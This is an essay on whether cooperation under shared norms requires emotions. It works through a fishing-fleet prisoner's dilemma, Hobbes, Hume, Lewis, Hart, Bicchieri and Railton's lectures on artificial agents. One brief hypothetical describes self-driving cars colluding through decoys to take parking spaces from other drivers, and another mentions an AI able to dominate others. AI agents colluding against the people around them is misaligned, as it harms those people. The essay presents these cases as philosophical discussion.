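# Does norm-governed cooperation require emotions, or only self-regulation and commitment?

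## What a norm-governed practice is, and what it might need

Norms are social rules about what members of a community may, must or must not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives as examples the rules against theft and promise-breaking, and those on how close to stand to someone in conversation. People follow such rules and object when others break them. As they do so, they usually feel guilt over their own lapses, resentment at other people's, or loyalty to the group whose rule it is.

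The dispute over how much the feelings matter is old. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on normativity, the twentieth-century psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development as growth in explicit reasoning, following a model that goes back to Kant. Later researchers, including Jonathan Haidt and Shaun Nichols, gave intuition and feeling a much larger role. Their work belongs with sentimentalism, the family of views on which moral judgements or norms depend on emotions.

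The rival view treats emotions as one of several means to norm-governed cooperation. On this view, an agent that can represent goals, foresee outcomes, regulate its conduct and keep a commitment could live by shared rules, whatever emotions it has or lacks. Which side is right depends partly on evidence and partly on what people mean by "norm", "emotion" and "requires". Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once those words are defined.

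### From a regularity to a standard

Four boats fish the same bay, and each brings home forty crates a night because that is all its hold can take. This is only a regularity. If one skipper buys a bigger boat and lands sixty, the others may envy the catch, but they have no grounds for complaint. Now suppose that stocks fall and the crews agree that no boat will take more than forty crates a night. If the same skipper lands sixty again, the skipper has done something wrong, even though every boat's catch is the same as before.

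Three features distinguish the agreed limit from the earlier coincidence. The crews treat forty crates as a standard for judging any night's catch, including their own. They take the limit as a reason, so a skipper who turns for home with room left in the hold can cite it to explain why. They also criticise a crew that goes over, and regard that criticism as fair. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used these features to distinguish social rules from habits. Shapiro points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that people can share a habit without noticing it, and without wanting to teach it or keep it going. A norm-governed practice is a shared pattern of conduct that participants treat as a standard, so that departures count as mistakes or wrongs and not only as surprises.

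The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes statistical from normative expectations. Someone who has watched the boats for a month can predict forty crates tonight, and should revise that prediction if it fails. But when a crew breaks the agreement, the others keep the limit and fault the crew. The entry adds that a norm must be possible to break. If a boat's winch locks at the fortieth crate, the boat conforms to the limit without following a rule.

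None of the marks mentions a feeling. Hart, on Shapiro's reading, denied that accepting a rule consists in any "feelings of compulsion", and allowed that people might accept one for almost any reason, long-term self-interest included. Nor do feelings appear in the list that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) give of the materials from which philosophers have recently built social norms: expectations, preferences, commitments and practices of conforming. This is not yet an argument against sentimentalism. A sentimentalist can accept all three marks and then ask what it is to regard a criticism as fair, and not merely as useful for keeping catches down. Perhaps it is to stand behind one's resentment. (Resentment, guilt and gratitude are among what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, our responses to the good or ill will people show.)

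Hart's tolerance about motives also has critics. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera 2022) places norms on three scales: how widely people take the norm to apply, how far they follow it for its own sake, and how little deviation they tolerate. By this measure, a crew that keeps the limit only for fear of a fine follows the norm without endorsing it. To endorse it sincerely, the crew would have to find compliance rewarding in itself. This stricter test does not obviously require feeling, because the paper uses ideas from reinforcement learning, where a reward is any signal that an agent learns to increase.

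### One crew's chance to cheat

One night one of the four crews is alone in fog over a large shoal, and a buyer in another port will take its fish without asking questions, so nobody will ever learn how much it caught. Does it stop at forty? In an interview with Devolder (2022), the philosopher Peter Railton used a version of the case with no people aboard, in which automated fishing boats that value only their own catch will overfish the waters they share.

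Game theorists study this temptation as the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one crew's earnings over a season, in arbitrary units.

| | The other three keep the limit | The other three overfish |
|---|---|---|
| This crew keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| This crew overfishes | 5 | 1 |

If the others keep the limit, a crew earns 5 by overfishing instead of 3. If the others overfish, it earns 1 by overfishing instead of 0. When the other crews split, the payoffs fall in between, and overfishing still earns more. So a crew that cares only about its own earnings overfishes whatever it expects the others to do. If all four crews reason this way, each ends the season with 1 when it could have had 3. Universal overfishing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone.

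The original game has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. The fishing boats are closer to a public goods game, in which many players can each profit from a common resource without contributing to it. In the laboratory, players tend to cooperate at first but stop over several rounds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* reports that cooperation became stable when players could pay to punish free-riders, though the net gain was low after the costs of punishment.

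The game changes if a crew that overfishes while the others hold back loses 2.5 units by doing so, which lowers its payoff from 5 to 2.5. Keeping the limit is now the better choice if the others keep it (3 against 2.5), while overfishing is still better if they overfish (1 against 0). This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each. It has two equilibria, while the prisoner's dilemma has one, as Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* notes. The crew's problem is now whether it can count on the others to keep the limit. If the other three all keep it with probability *p* and otherwise all overfish, keeping the limit earns 3*p* on average and overfishing earns 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so keeping it is better only if *p* is above two thirds. *Assuring* (2010) argues that each of the usual ways out of a prisoner's dilemma, when tried in practice,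 leaves people in an assurance game, a close relative of the stag hunt in which cooperation is likewise the better choice if one can count on the others.

The missing 2.5 units could come from a fine, the loss of a good name in the harbour, or guilt at having cheated people who kept their word. They could also come from valuing the other crews' catches, so that a crew counts the others' loss as partly its own. The arithmetic is the same in every case. Commitment works differently, because a crew that refuses to reopen the question never compares the payoffs in the table.

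The fog removes the threat of a fine or a damaged reputation. The remaining motives are guilt, concern for the others and commitment. Much of the dispute is over whether concern and commitment can keep a crew to forty crates without guilt, or something like it, supporting them.

### Emotions, their work and their feel

An affective state is an emotion or feeling that evaluates something as good or bad and moves the agent accordingly. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something because another person feels it, and only this kind of empathy is an affective state. A skipper who sees a neighbour's patched nets and infers a bad season is using cognitive empathy. If the sight also disheartens the skipper, that is affective empathy. Cognitive empathy can support a norm, but it can also help someone get round it, because a cheat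 needs to judge when the others will be looking elsewhere.

Guilt is the painful sense of having done wrong oneself. It keeps attention on the wrong and on whoever suffered by it, and it prompts confession, repair and better conduct next time. People also anticipate guilt, and that alone may be enough to send a boat home. Loyalty is a slower, less episodic attachment to particular people or to a group. It leads a person to give their interests extra weight and to stay with them when leaving would be more advantageous. Loyalty can support a norm, but it can also pull against one. A deckhand loyal to the skipper, for example, may keep quiet about the sixty crates.

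Each of these descriptions mixes what an emotion does with how it feels. Guilt has a functional role in that a breach triggers it, and it then redirects attention, makes a repeat less attractive and motivates repair. There is also something it is like to feel guilt, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. In people the two normally occur together, but we can at least conceive of them separately. A functional emotion is a state that plays an emotion's role in attention, motivation and behaviour, whether or not anyone feels it. Suppose an autopilot lands sixty crates by mistake, then marks the event as a serious loss, cuts its next catches to compensate and warns the other boats. It has something with much of guilt's role. Whether it feels anything is a separate question, and so is whether that matters to the other boats.

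On the rival view, certain capacities would be enough without emotions. In the first of three lectures at Oxford, Railton (2022) took a list of such capacities from engineering. An agent has goal-like states, which rank outcomes, and belief-like states, which assign probabilities. It generates possible courses of action, simulates and evaluates them, and picks one. It then plans, acts, monitors the result and adjusts both its goals and its beliefs. Railton held that these capacities suffice for agents to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation, without consciousness or feelings. In the third lecture, Railton (2022) added that the motives that sustain cooperation do not depend on moral emotions either.

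The capacities on the engineering list are not enough to keep a crew within the catch limit in fog. An agent that evaluates its options afresh each night, counting only its own catch, will overfish, and better simulations will help it see the opportunity sooner. To keep to the limit, the agent must either give weight to the other crews' goals or not treat the limit as one more option to evaluate. The capacities at issue therefore include foresight, self-control, representing other agents' goals and keeping to a commitment. The two sides disagree about whether a mind could have all of these without any affective states.

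### Four readings of "requires"

Someone who says that the catch limit requires emotions might mean any of four things.

The claim may be constitutive, meaning that emotions are part of what a norm is. On this view, at least part of what makes the limit a norm is that the crews are disposed to feel guilty about breaking it and to resent those who do. Without those dispositions, the forty-crate limit goes back to being a habit or a bargain, even if every boat still lands exactly forty.

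A more modest claim is that the limit could perhaps be a norm among creatures without feelings, but humans without feelings would lack the motivation to keep it on a foggy night. Psychologists can test this by studying people whose emotions are unusual.

Or the claim may be historical, that without emotions no such practice could have evolved and no child could learn one. On this reading, the practice might continue without emotions once it had evolved or been learned. Gonzalez-Cabrera's proposed evolutionary sequence runs from goal-directed control through mindreading and instrumental reasoning to shared intentionality (the capacity to pursue goals together as a "we"), and then to the representation of social norms. None of these steps is an emotion, but emotions could still have driven some of them. The field has no agreed account of the psychology of norms. *A pluralistic framework for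 the psychology of norms* lists reinforcement learning, shared intentionality and special-purpose adaptations among the rival explanations.

Finally, the claim may be that no possible agent, machine or human, could take part in a norm-governed practice without emotions. This universal reading is the easiest to refute, because a single possible fleet that shows all three marks and feels nothing would be a counterexample.

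The constitutive claim entails the universal one, because if guilt is part of what a norm is, nobody can have the norm without the guilt. The motivational and historical claims don't entail either of these, so a person can accept them and reject the other two. Such a person could say that human crews would cheat in the fog if they felt no guilt, and that their ancestors learned to share through sympathy, but that four autopilots that hold one another to forty crates still have a norm. The opposite combination is also coherent. The limit might count as a norm only because the crews would resent a breach, even if they go home out of habit on most nights. Evidence that a skipper kept the limit without feeling anything would then not refute the constitutive claim.

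The constitutive claim is ambiguous about who must have emotions. Suppose an autopilot replaces one of the four crews, while the other three are still quick to resent a breach. If emotions need only be present somewhere in the practice, the autopilot can take part because the other crews have them. If every participant must have them, it cannot. A clean test of the claim needs a fleet in which none of the four participants feels anything, because both readings then give the same answer.

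### Taking part and being a full moral agent

Taking part in a normative practice requires less than full moral agency. A five-year-old can take turns, protest when someone jumps the queue and accept a scolding for doing the same, but sensible adults do not hold the child fully responsible. A full moral agent understands right and wrong as such, can answer for what it does and can fairly be blamed. In the second Oxford lecture, Railton (2022) allowed that full moral agency might involve self-consciousness, moral emotions and a capacity for practical reasoning, and he did not expect artificial systems to have these soon. He claimed only that such systems could take part in a moral social contract as "allies" with whom people cooperate on terms good for both.

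So even if nobody can be blameworthy without a capacity for guilt, an autopilot might still be able to keep a catch limit. Keeping to forty crates for ten years, however, would not make it blameworthy on the night it took sixty. Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, objects that the language of the social contract changes meaning when applied to such partners. A friend who fails to turn up betrays one's trust, while a computer that breaks down only frustrates one's reliance on it, and people normally reserve full trust for full moral agents.

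The two questions do meet on the subject of criticism. A norm-governed practice needs participants who regard criticism of a breach as fair. Unfeeling boats qualify if it is enough that the target takes the criticism as a reason to change course, but they fail even as participants if criticism is fair only when its target could feel hurt by it.

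## Cooperation among reasonable agents that feel nothing

The argument that cooperation does not require feelings predates artificial agents. It bases cooperation on foresight, self-control and some regard for what other agents want. Hobbes, Kant and Adam Smith each relied on some of these, and Railton applied them to artificial agents in his Oxford lectures.

### Peace without affection

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people of roughly equal strength living without a government. They compete for the same goods, strike first out of distrust and fight over slights. All of them would be better off at peace, and Hobbes set out the terms as "laws of nature", meaning conclusions of reason about how to stay alive. People should seek peace where there is hope of it, and be content with as much liberty as they would allow others. They should keep their covenants, which are agreements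 in which at least one side has yet to do its part. They should respond to gifts so that the giver has no reason to regret them, accommodate themselves to one another, and pardon offenders who repent. Hobbes argued for these laws on the ground that breaking them leads back to war.

Hobbes attributed the obvious objection to a character he called the Foole, who argues that if people may do whatever preserves them, it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits them. The crew alone in the fog could say the same. Hobbes replied that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so a lucky escape does not make it wise. In a state of war nobody survives without allies. Someone who betrays them can stay in the alliance only if they fail to notice, and a prudent person does not rely on other people's mistakes to survive.

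This reply requires agents to have foresight, but not to feel guilt. But it works only if a cheat risks discovery and has too much to lose from expulsion. A crew that knows the fog will hide it can accept the whole argument and still take sixty crates. David Gauthier later tried to solve this problem by arguing that it is rational to become the kind of agent who keeps such agreements.

Kant held in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if the devils were intelligent. Each devil sees that everyone needs laws but secretly means to exempt itself. A good constitution makes these intentions check one another, so that in public the devils behave as if they had no such intentions. Adam Smith gave a milder example in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where he wrote that merchants who feel no love or gratitude for one another can still keep a society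 going, because they see that it is useful and trade services at agreed prices. Such a society is less happy than an affectionate one, but it lasts unless its members stand ready to injure one another.

These writers were all describing agents with emotions. Hobbes's people want peace because they fear death and hope for a comfortable life, and he thought fear was the only passion that could reliably make people keep their word. Kant's devils need coercive law because each would otherwise act on its secret intention. Smith thought people could do without kindness more easily than without justice, but he called resentment the safeguard of justice and said that wrongdoers' own dread of the punishment they deserve also protects it.

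A defender of unfeeling cooperation can argue that goals and calculation could replace some emotions. A machine can have self-preservation as a goal without fearing death, and a fine can deter any agent that counts its costs. Resentment is harder to replace as a motive for punishing cheats. Punishment usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher, and a merchant who thinks only of the next bargain has little reason to make it.

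### What Railton put into the agent

Railton began with the engineering list of an agent's capacities, which even rats have. Brain recordings show that a rat at a fork in a maze activates its map of one arm and then of the other before it moves, and that its brain runs through routes it has never taken while it sleeps. A rat presumably has no concept of a reason, but it can compare two courses of action and take the better one.

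Railton's next requirement was apt responsiveness, which means noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, such as harm, risk, deception and unfairness, and acting suitably. Railton compared this with chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play above human level from the rules and the results of games against itself. Nobody told it which features of a position matter, and Railton did not suppose that it understood what a game is. Similarly, an agent might respond well to unfairness without understanding fairness.

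Such an agent would also need some independence. Railton's example in the first lecture is a home-care machine whose patient shows signs of depression and does not want to take a prescribed medicine. A machine that simply goes along with the patient's preference is failing at its job.

The chess comparison has a weak point, because living together, unlike chess, has no final score. Railton's answer was to give the agent certain motives from the start, which he took from research on small children. One is default cooperation, a readiness to help or join in that the agent can withdraw if others abuse it. Another is indirect reciprocity, as when hunter-gatherers share a kill without keeping exact accounts, because each contributes to the group and each relies on it when young, old or injured. The agent also needs some intrinsic concern for how others fare and what they think of it.

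These motives are not a moral code, and Railton thought children need them just as much to learn a language. But they can produce what looks like moral independence. In one of Railton's illustrations, a substitute teacher tells the class to raise their hands before speaking, and the children comply. If the teacher instead tells them to jab a pencil into a classmate's arm, children of three or four refuse, saying it would hurt or be unfair.

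The contrast with chimpanzees suggests that intelligence is not enough for cooperation. In an experiment Railton described, two chimps had to pull a board together to bring food within reach. They succeeded when the food was in two separate dishes. When it was in one tray between them, the dominant chimp pushed the other away, and the subordinate stopped helping. The dominant chimp could have foreseen that it would lose its partner, but it was unwilling to share.

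This proves little directly about agents that feel nothing. The children have feelings as well as cooperative motives, so studying them cannot show that the motives would work alone. Chimps very probably have feelings too, which at least suggests that having feelings does not guarantee cooperation. Railton's case for separating cooperative motives from feelings rests instead on the claim that an engineer could write each motive into a value function, the ranking by which an artificial agent chooses. Experiments with learning agents can test whether that works.

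### Merging traffic

Railton's main example is a self-driving car that has to join a busy road. The driver behind a gap in the traffic has slowed a little, and may be letting the car in or may be about to speed up and close the gap. To tell which, the self-driving car must work out what the other driver wants and expects. Railton described British research on cars that do this by inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In simulations, these cars merged better than cars that calculated only speeds and distances.

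That much is cognitive empathy, and a selfish driver needs it too. Railton also claimed that a car that acts only to improve its own arrival time will drive badly. He distinguished a rational self-interested agent, which seeks only its own advantage, from a "reasonable" one, which also gives way, returns favours and gives some weight to other drivers' progress. If two self-interested cars meet at a junction where neither has priority, neither sees any advantage in letting the other go first, so both wait indefinitely. A reasonable car gives way and expects some other car to do the same for it later.

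Railton's junction case is weaker evidence than his roadworks case. At the junction, both cars would rather go second than not move at all, so even selfish cars could settle the matter with a convention, such as giving way to the right. Railton agreed that conventions solve many such problems, for instance whether passengers get off a train before others board. The roadworks case is closer to the catch limit. Drivers have formed a single lane in good time, and one car races up the empty lane to push in at the front. That car gains at the others' expense, and a convention alone gives it no reason to stop.

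Human drivers respond by closing the gaps. Railton said that artificial drivers would have to be able to do this too, and that they could also share ratings of each other's conduct, as passengers and drivers do on ride-hailing apps. But the same abilities would let them collude. Railton imagined the Teslas in a crowded car park sending out decoys so that other Teslas get the spaces. The Teslas would be cooperative and considerate towards each other, but the arrangement would still be unfair to everyone else.

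Railton was willing to call this sort of agent an ally, though not a full moral agent. The alliance depends on a condition he took from Hobbes, that the laws of reasonableness hold among agents of roughly equal power. If one agent could dominate the rest, it would have less to gain from their goodwill. Railton doubted that a very intelligent agent would want to dominate, since it could achieve more with willing partners. But this is a hope about the agent's goals, and the argument from mutual advantage does not establish it.

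### How much concern is enough

Railton told Devolder that concern for others could mean giving some weight to another agent's utility function or value function, and need not mean "caring with a warm heart". We can then ask how much weight an agent needs to give.

Two boats face the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both keep the limit, 1 each if both overfish, and, if only one overfishes, 5 for that boat and 0 for the other. Each boat ranks the outcomes by its own earnings plus *w* times the other's. A boat is selfish if *w* is 0 and gives both boats' earnings equal weight if *w* is 1.

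| | Other boat keeps the limit | Other boat overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| This boat keeps the limit | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| This boat overfishes | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If the other boat overfishes, keeping the limit is better when 5*w* is more than 1 + *w*, which means *w* must be above 1/4. If the other boat keeps the limit, keeping it too is better when 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, so *w* must be above 2/3. A boat therefore needs less concern to cooperate with a cheat than with an honest partner, because this kind of concern depends on results, not on what anyone deserves. By keeping the limit, the boat gives up 1 so that a cheat gains 4, but gives up 2 to spare an honest partner a loss of 3.

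A boat with *w* above 2/3 keeps the limit whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. If *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3 for both boats, say 1/2, each does best by overfishing when the other holds back and by holding back when the other overfishes. In one stable outcome, the first boat overfishes and earns 5 every night, while the second holds back and earns nothing because it prefers this to both overfishing. An agent with some concern for others can therefore earn less than it would if it had none.

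In Railton's wording, the other boat's value function may already include concern for this boat, so giving weight to that function partly means giving weight to the other boat's concern for this one. If each boat's value is its own earnings plus *w* times the other's value, then each value works out as (own earnings + *w* × other's earnings) divided by 1 − *w*². For any *w* below 1, the divisor is the same positive number for every outcome, so this complication doesn't change the ranking or the thresholds.

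The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If overfishing alone earned 7 instead of 5, a boat would need a *w* above 4/3 to keep the limit with an honest partner, which means giving more weight to the other boat's earnings than to its own.

### When the boats meet again

Fishing crews that share a bay usually meet more than once, which may give even selfish crews a reason to hold back. Suppose each crew keeps to the limit until the other breaks it, then overfishes forever. Suppose each also values a night's earnings at *d* times the previous night's. The discount factor *d* can express impatience or the chance that there will be another night.

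A boat that cheats tonight earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. On every later night it earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. The later losses have a total present value of 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is 1/2 or more. So if there is at least an even chance each night that the boats will meet again, unforgiving retaliation can sustain the limit between boats that care nothing for each other.

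When the end is open and *d* is high enough, cooperation is an equilibrium for selfish agents as well, so a reasonable agent differs much less from a far-sighted selfish one than Railton suggested. Railton tended to describe self-interested agents as bound to defect from the first round. That is right if they meet only once, or if everyone knows which round is the last. Selfish agents will defect in a known last round because there is no future to protect. They therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

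One agent still has to cooperate first, and Railton's Hobbesian solution was for it to do so without any security. It gives something up by cooperating, which makes the move a credible sign of good intentions. The other agent recognises the move as a free gift, follows the law of gratitude and cooperates in the next round. If the other agent first defects and then reconsiders, the law of pardon requires the first agent to try again.

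If the other boat overfishes on the first night, a boat that holds back loses 1. If its restraint leads the other boat to hold back too, it gains 2 on every later night. With a nine-in-ten chance of another night each time, those gains add up to 18 on average, so holding back first is worthwhile if the chance that it works is more than one in eighteen. A prudent selfish agent could therefore make the same opening move.

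Hobbes was more wary. In Part I of *Leviathan*, he treated covenants of mutual trust as invalid while either side fears that the other will not perform. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he held that valid covenants begin only with a civil power "sufficient to compel men to keep them", and he warned that a person who keeps faith where nobody else does becomes easy to exploit. Railton has a fair answer, that an unsecured first move is a gift rather than a covenant, and that people must already cooperate to some extent before they can create a sovereign. This may explain how governments begin, but it does not protect the person who moves first.

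Permanent retaliation is a poor policy if boats ever make mistakes, since one faulty set of scales would end cooperation for good. A more forgiving boat copies whatever the other did the night before. But then a cheat can alternate, earning 5 one night and 0 the next, where honest fishing would earn 3 and 3. Honesty is the better choice only if 3 + 3*d* is at least 5. Forgiving agents therefore need a longer future together than vengeful ones, with *d* at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

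Moderate concern for the other boat helps sustain the limit, but too much weakens the threat of retaliation. If *w* is 1/4, unforgiving retaliation sustains the limit when *d* is at least 1/3. If *w* is above 1/4, a boat would rather keep to the limit when the other cheats than join in the overfishing, so it no longer has a reason to carry out its threat. Railton described a similar weakness in Waymo's self-driving cars. Californian drivers learned that if they jumped in ahead of one at a junction, it would stop and wait while traffic built up behind it, so the cars had to become more assertive.

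None of the repeated-game results help with the crew in the fog, because nobody can retaliate for a catch that stays secret. Railton's argument there rests only on concern, with *w* above 2/3.

### Is the weight an emotion under another name?

A sentimentalist may say that Railton has reintroduced feelings under another name. The weight *w* makes another boat's empty hold count as bad and can make a boat return before it is full, so it seems to fit the definition of an affective state. If that is all sympathy does, then an agent with a high *w* has sympathy, or at least a functional version of it.

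On this definition, though, any agent with a goal would have an emotion, because a goal makes some outcomes count as good or bad and moves the agent. A chess program would have an affective attitude to checkmate. The claim that cooperation requires emotions would then be true, but it would mean only that cooperation requires goals. Emotions as people know them involve more than having a goal. Guilt, for example, follows a particular wrong and fades after repair, whereas *w* stays in the value function on both good nights and bad ones.

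Evidence that Railton himself cited gives the sentimentalist a better argument. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Railton reported that people in small-scale societies around the world turned down low offers, sometimes at real cost to themselves. He took this to show that human beings are more like Hobbes's reasonable agents than the economist's selfish ones.

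People who reject offers are certainly not selfish, but a positive *w* cannot explain their behavior. Rejecting an offer leaves both players worse off, so an agent that gives any positive weight to the other's earnings has even more reason to accept than a selfish agent has. Their refusal looks like resentment.

Railton's list of human motives includes a disposition to punish unfairness even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off, alongside concern for reputation, reciprocity and a tendency to follow prevailing norms. He thought the length of the list was an advantage. An agent with any single motive would be easy to exploit, and engineers build redundancy into safe systems so that one part can fail without disaster. An engineer could also add the punishing disposition to a machine's value function. The machine would then have a weight for others' welfare, a separate penalty for unfairness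 and a readiness to retaliate at a loss to itself. Together these do much of what resentment does, and whether they count as an emotion depends on whether playing that role is enough. Railton needs only the narrower claim that nobody has to feel resentment.

He told Devolder that machines without emotions might even be less vengeful and less short-sighted than people, because they could simulate where a quarrel would lead.

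### Interests without well-being

Hobbes's people make peace because each of them benefits, and the argument assumes that unfeeling agents can benefit too. Kiener reports that several members of Railton's audience, including the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, questioned that assumption. On their view, satisfying an interest makes its owner's life go better, so artificial systems, which have no well-being, have no interests in the relevant sense and gain nothing from a contract for mutual benefit.

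Railton granted that machine interests differ from human ones but maintained that they are real, because events can advance or set back a system's objectives as its value function defines them. In the third lecture he defended this use of the word "interest" with an analogy. Students ask the head of a college why it has not sold its shares in oil companies. The head and everyone on the board may personally want to sell, but their job is to ask what is in the college's interest, and they think selling would reduce its income. If they ignored that interest, donors could take them to court, where judges would have to decide what it was. The college's interest need not match that of any board member, even though the college itself is not conscious.

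The analogy shows that people already reason carefully about the interests of things that feel nothing, but these interests may not be independent of anyone's well-being. A college exists for its students and scholars, and if it never made anyone's life better or worse, a judge might wonder why its income mattered. Similarly, an autopilot's "interest" in a good catch may belong to the boat's owner.

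Railton also argued more directly, telling Devolder that much of what matters to people matters because of their goals and not because of how it feels, and that many feelings matter only because they bear on those goals. Someone can accept this about people and still think that frustrating a goal is bad for anyone only if the goal belongs to a being with a life of its own.

Whether unfeeling agents can cooperate does not depend on whether Railton is right in this dispute. The calculations with *w* and *d* assume only that agents consistently rank outcomes and act on the ranking, so the results would be the same even if the boats' earnings were good for nobody. McMahan's objection is stronger against the idea of a contract, in which the parties owe each other a fair share of the benefits. If nothing is good or bad for an autopilot, it is hard to see how the other crews could treat it unfairly.

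### Concern is not yet a rule

Even a boat with perfect concern for the others would sometimes break the catch limit. Suppose the bay can absorb excess fishing from one boat but not from four. A boat that takes sixty crates in the fog gains 2, and each of the other three loses 0.5. With a *w* of 1, the boat counts the others' losses as fully as its own gain, and it overfishes because 2 is more than their total loss of 1.5. If all four boats reason this way on the same night, each expecting the others to hold back, the stock collapses.

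The crews agreed on a limit of forty crates, so the others would call the boat's forty-first crate a breach even if no other boat exceeded the limit and the fleet as a whole came out ahead. An agent that gives weight to others' earnings can rank outcomes by how they affect everyone, but that ranking doesn't make it wrong to break the agreement.

Railton's agents have more to work with than the weight. Railton observed that people treat a defection as a kind of mistake and, up to a point, respond by trying to bring the offender back into the community. He also thought that a competent machine would have to state its own weights and assess whether they suit the situation. A boat that could do this could take in a complaint about the sixty crates, accept it and change its conduct. It would still have no reason to stop at forty on a night when its best calculation, including everyone's interests,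 favours sixty.

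## Rules, plans and joint commitments as ways of binding oneself

A boat that stops at forty crates when it calculates that sixty would be better must be treating the agreement itself as a reason to stop. Philosophers have explained in several ways, without appealing to anyone's feelings, how a shared practice could provide such a reason. Most of them build on David Hume's account of convention or react against it.

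### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume described two people who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each rows because the other does, since a single oar only turns the boat in circles. Hume thought people came to leave each other's possessions alone in much the same way, and that languages and money also developed without promises.

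David Lewis turned this idea into a definition in *Convention* (1969). Suppose that boats in a narrow harbour channel keep to the right. The practice is a convention if five things are true in almost every meeting between boats:

1. Almost everyone conforms.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. No skipper wants a collision, for instance.
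4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more boat keep right, given that almost all the others do. This includes the skipper's own boat.
5. There is an alternative, such as keeping left, that almost everyone would prefer any one more boat to follow if almost all the others followed it.

Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that skippers know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The fifth clause excludes practices with no real alternative, so steering round a rock is not a convention, even if every boat does it.

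None of these clauses mentions a feeling, and people don't need one to settle on a convention either. *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, by Sugden, retells Gauthier's puzzle about two people who have agreed to meet off the 12.05 from Leicester to London in 1910. When they can no longer contact each other, they realise that two trains arrive at 12.05, one at St Pancras and one at Marylebone. Either station will do if both choose it. The railway into St Pancras ran more trains, so that station stands out, and each can expect the other to notice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, and people can find one just by guessing what will seem obvious to someone else.

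The catch limit fails the fourth clause of Lewis's definition of a convention, because a crew whose neighbours all stop at forty would rather take sixty. As in Railton's roadworks case, a convention alone cannot remove the temptation to cheat.

Even where a convention exists, it is not clear that anyone is entitled to complain when someone breaks it. If one rower stops pulling, the other has a reason to stop too and may well be annoyed, but neither promised to row. A skipper who keeps left where the convention is to keep right is being foolish, but it takes a further argument to show that the skipper has wronged anyone.

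Lewis thought it was easy to argue that people ought to follow their conventions. Someone who breaks a convention usually acts against their own preferences and frustrates other people's reasonable expectations, and most of us already believe that people ought not to do that. This is plausible, but it takes the "ought" from beliefs that people held before they had the convention. Ferreira (2017), in *Limited Conventions about Morals*, treats this as a strength, arguing that conventions fill in details that moral principles leave open. Customers queue in most shops but go straight to the counter in a crowded bar. Even if they all accept that they should take turns, they need the local convention to know how. Someone who pushes in at a shop then breaks the principle as well as the convention, and it is the principle that entitles the others to object.

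Hume's own answer relied on feeling. He held that self-interest leads people to set up rules of property, and that sympathy with the public interest leads them to call a breach of those rules wrong. The later theorists try to explain cooperation without sympathy.

### What others expect, and what they may demand

Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) deals with the temptation that Lewis left out, since its social norms apply where each person could gain at the others' expense. For such a norm to exist, enough people must know the rule and prefer to follow it when they hold two beliefs. One is that enough others follow it, which is an empirical expectation. The other is that enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't, which is a normative expectation. Gonzalez-Cabrera notes that writers often contrast these conditional norms with moral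 ones, which people are supposed to follow whatever others do.

In Bicchieri's model, a person's utility is their earnings minus *k* times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes, where *k* measures how sensitive the person is to the norm. In the fishing game, a boat that overfishes while its partner holds back earns 5 and reduces its partner's earnings by 3, so its utility is 5 − 3*k*. If *k* is above 2/3, the boat does better to keep the limit and earn 3. If the partner overfishes, the boat's condition for following the norm isn't met, and it overfishes too. Conditional norm-followers are therefore harder to exploit than boats that put a weight *w* on others' earnings, which made sacrifices for a cheat more readily than for an honest partner.

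Bicchieri wanted to explain what people do, and a theory can do that without showing that anyone is entitled to complain. Suppose most people in a harbour expect every crew to pay a gang for protection, and will make trouble for a crew that refuses. Each crew pays because the others do and because it fears the consequences. This seems to satisfy the conditions for a norm with sanctions, yet the crews owe the gang nothing. Bicchieri did recognise that people may also comply because they consider the others' expectation legitimate, but this raises the question of what makes it legitimate.

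Hart used a similar case in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman tells someone to hand over their money, we might say afterwards that the victim "was obliged" to pay, but not that the victim "had an obligation" to. A person can also have an obligation without being obliged in this sense, for instance when they are sure of never being found out. Having an obligation therefore cannot simply mean being likely to suffer for a breach, so the fog over the shoal makes no difference to whether the crew has an obligation to stop at forty.

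According to Hart, an obligation depends on a rule that people accept from the internal point of view, which he also called a "critical reflective attitude". Crews take this point of view when they treat forty crates as a standard for their catch and criticise breaches of it, while an observer who only predicts the catch does not.

Hart argued that this attitude is not a feeling of being bound. He granted that people who accept a rule often feel something like compulsion, but held that such feelings are neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to bind. A swindler who leaves without paying the rent had an obligation to pay it, even if he felt no pressure to. Chess players all move the queen in the same way and object when someone moves it differently, and they need no feeling of compulsion to do so.

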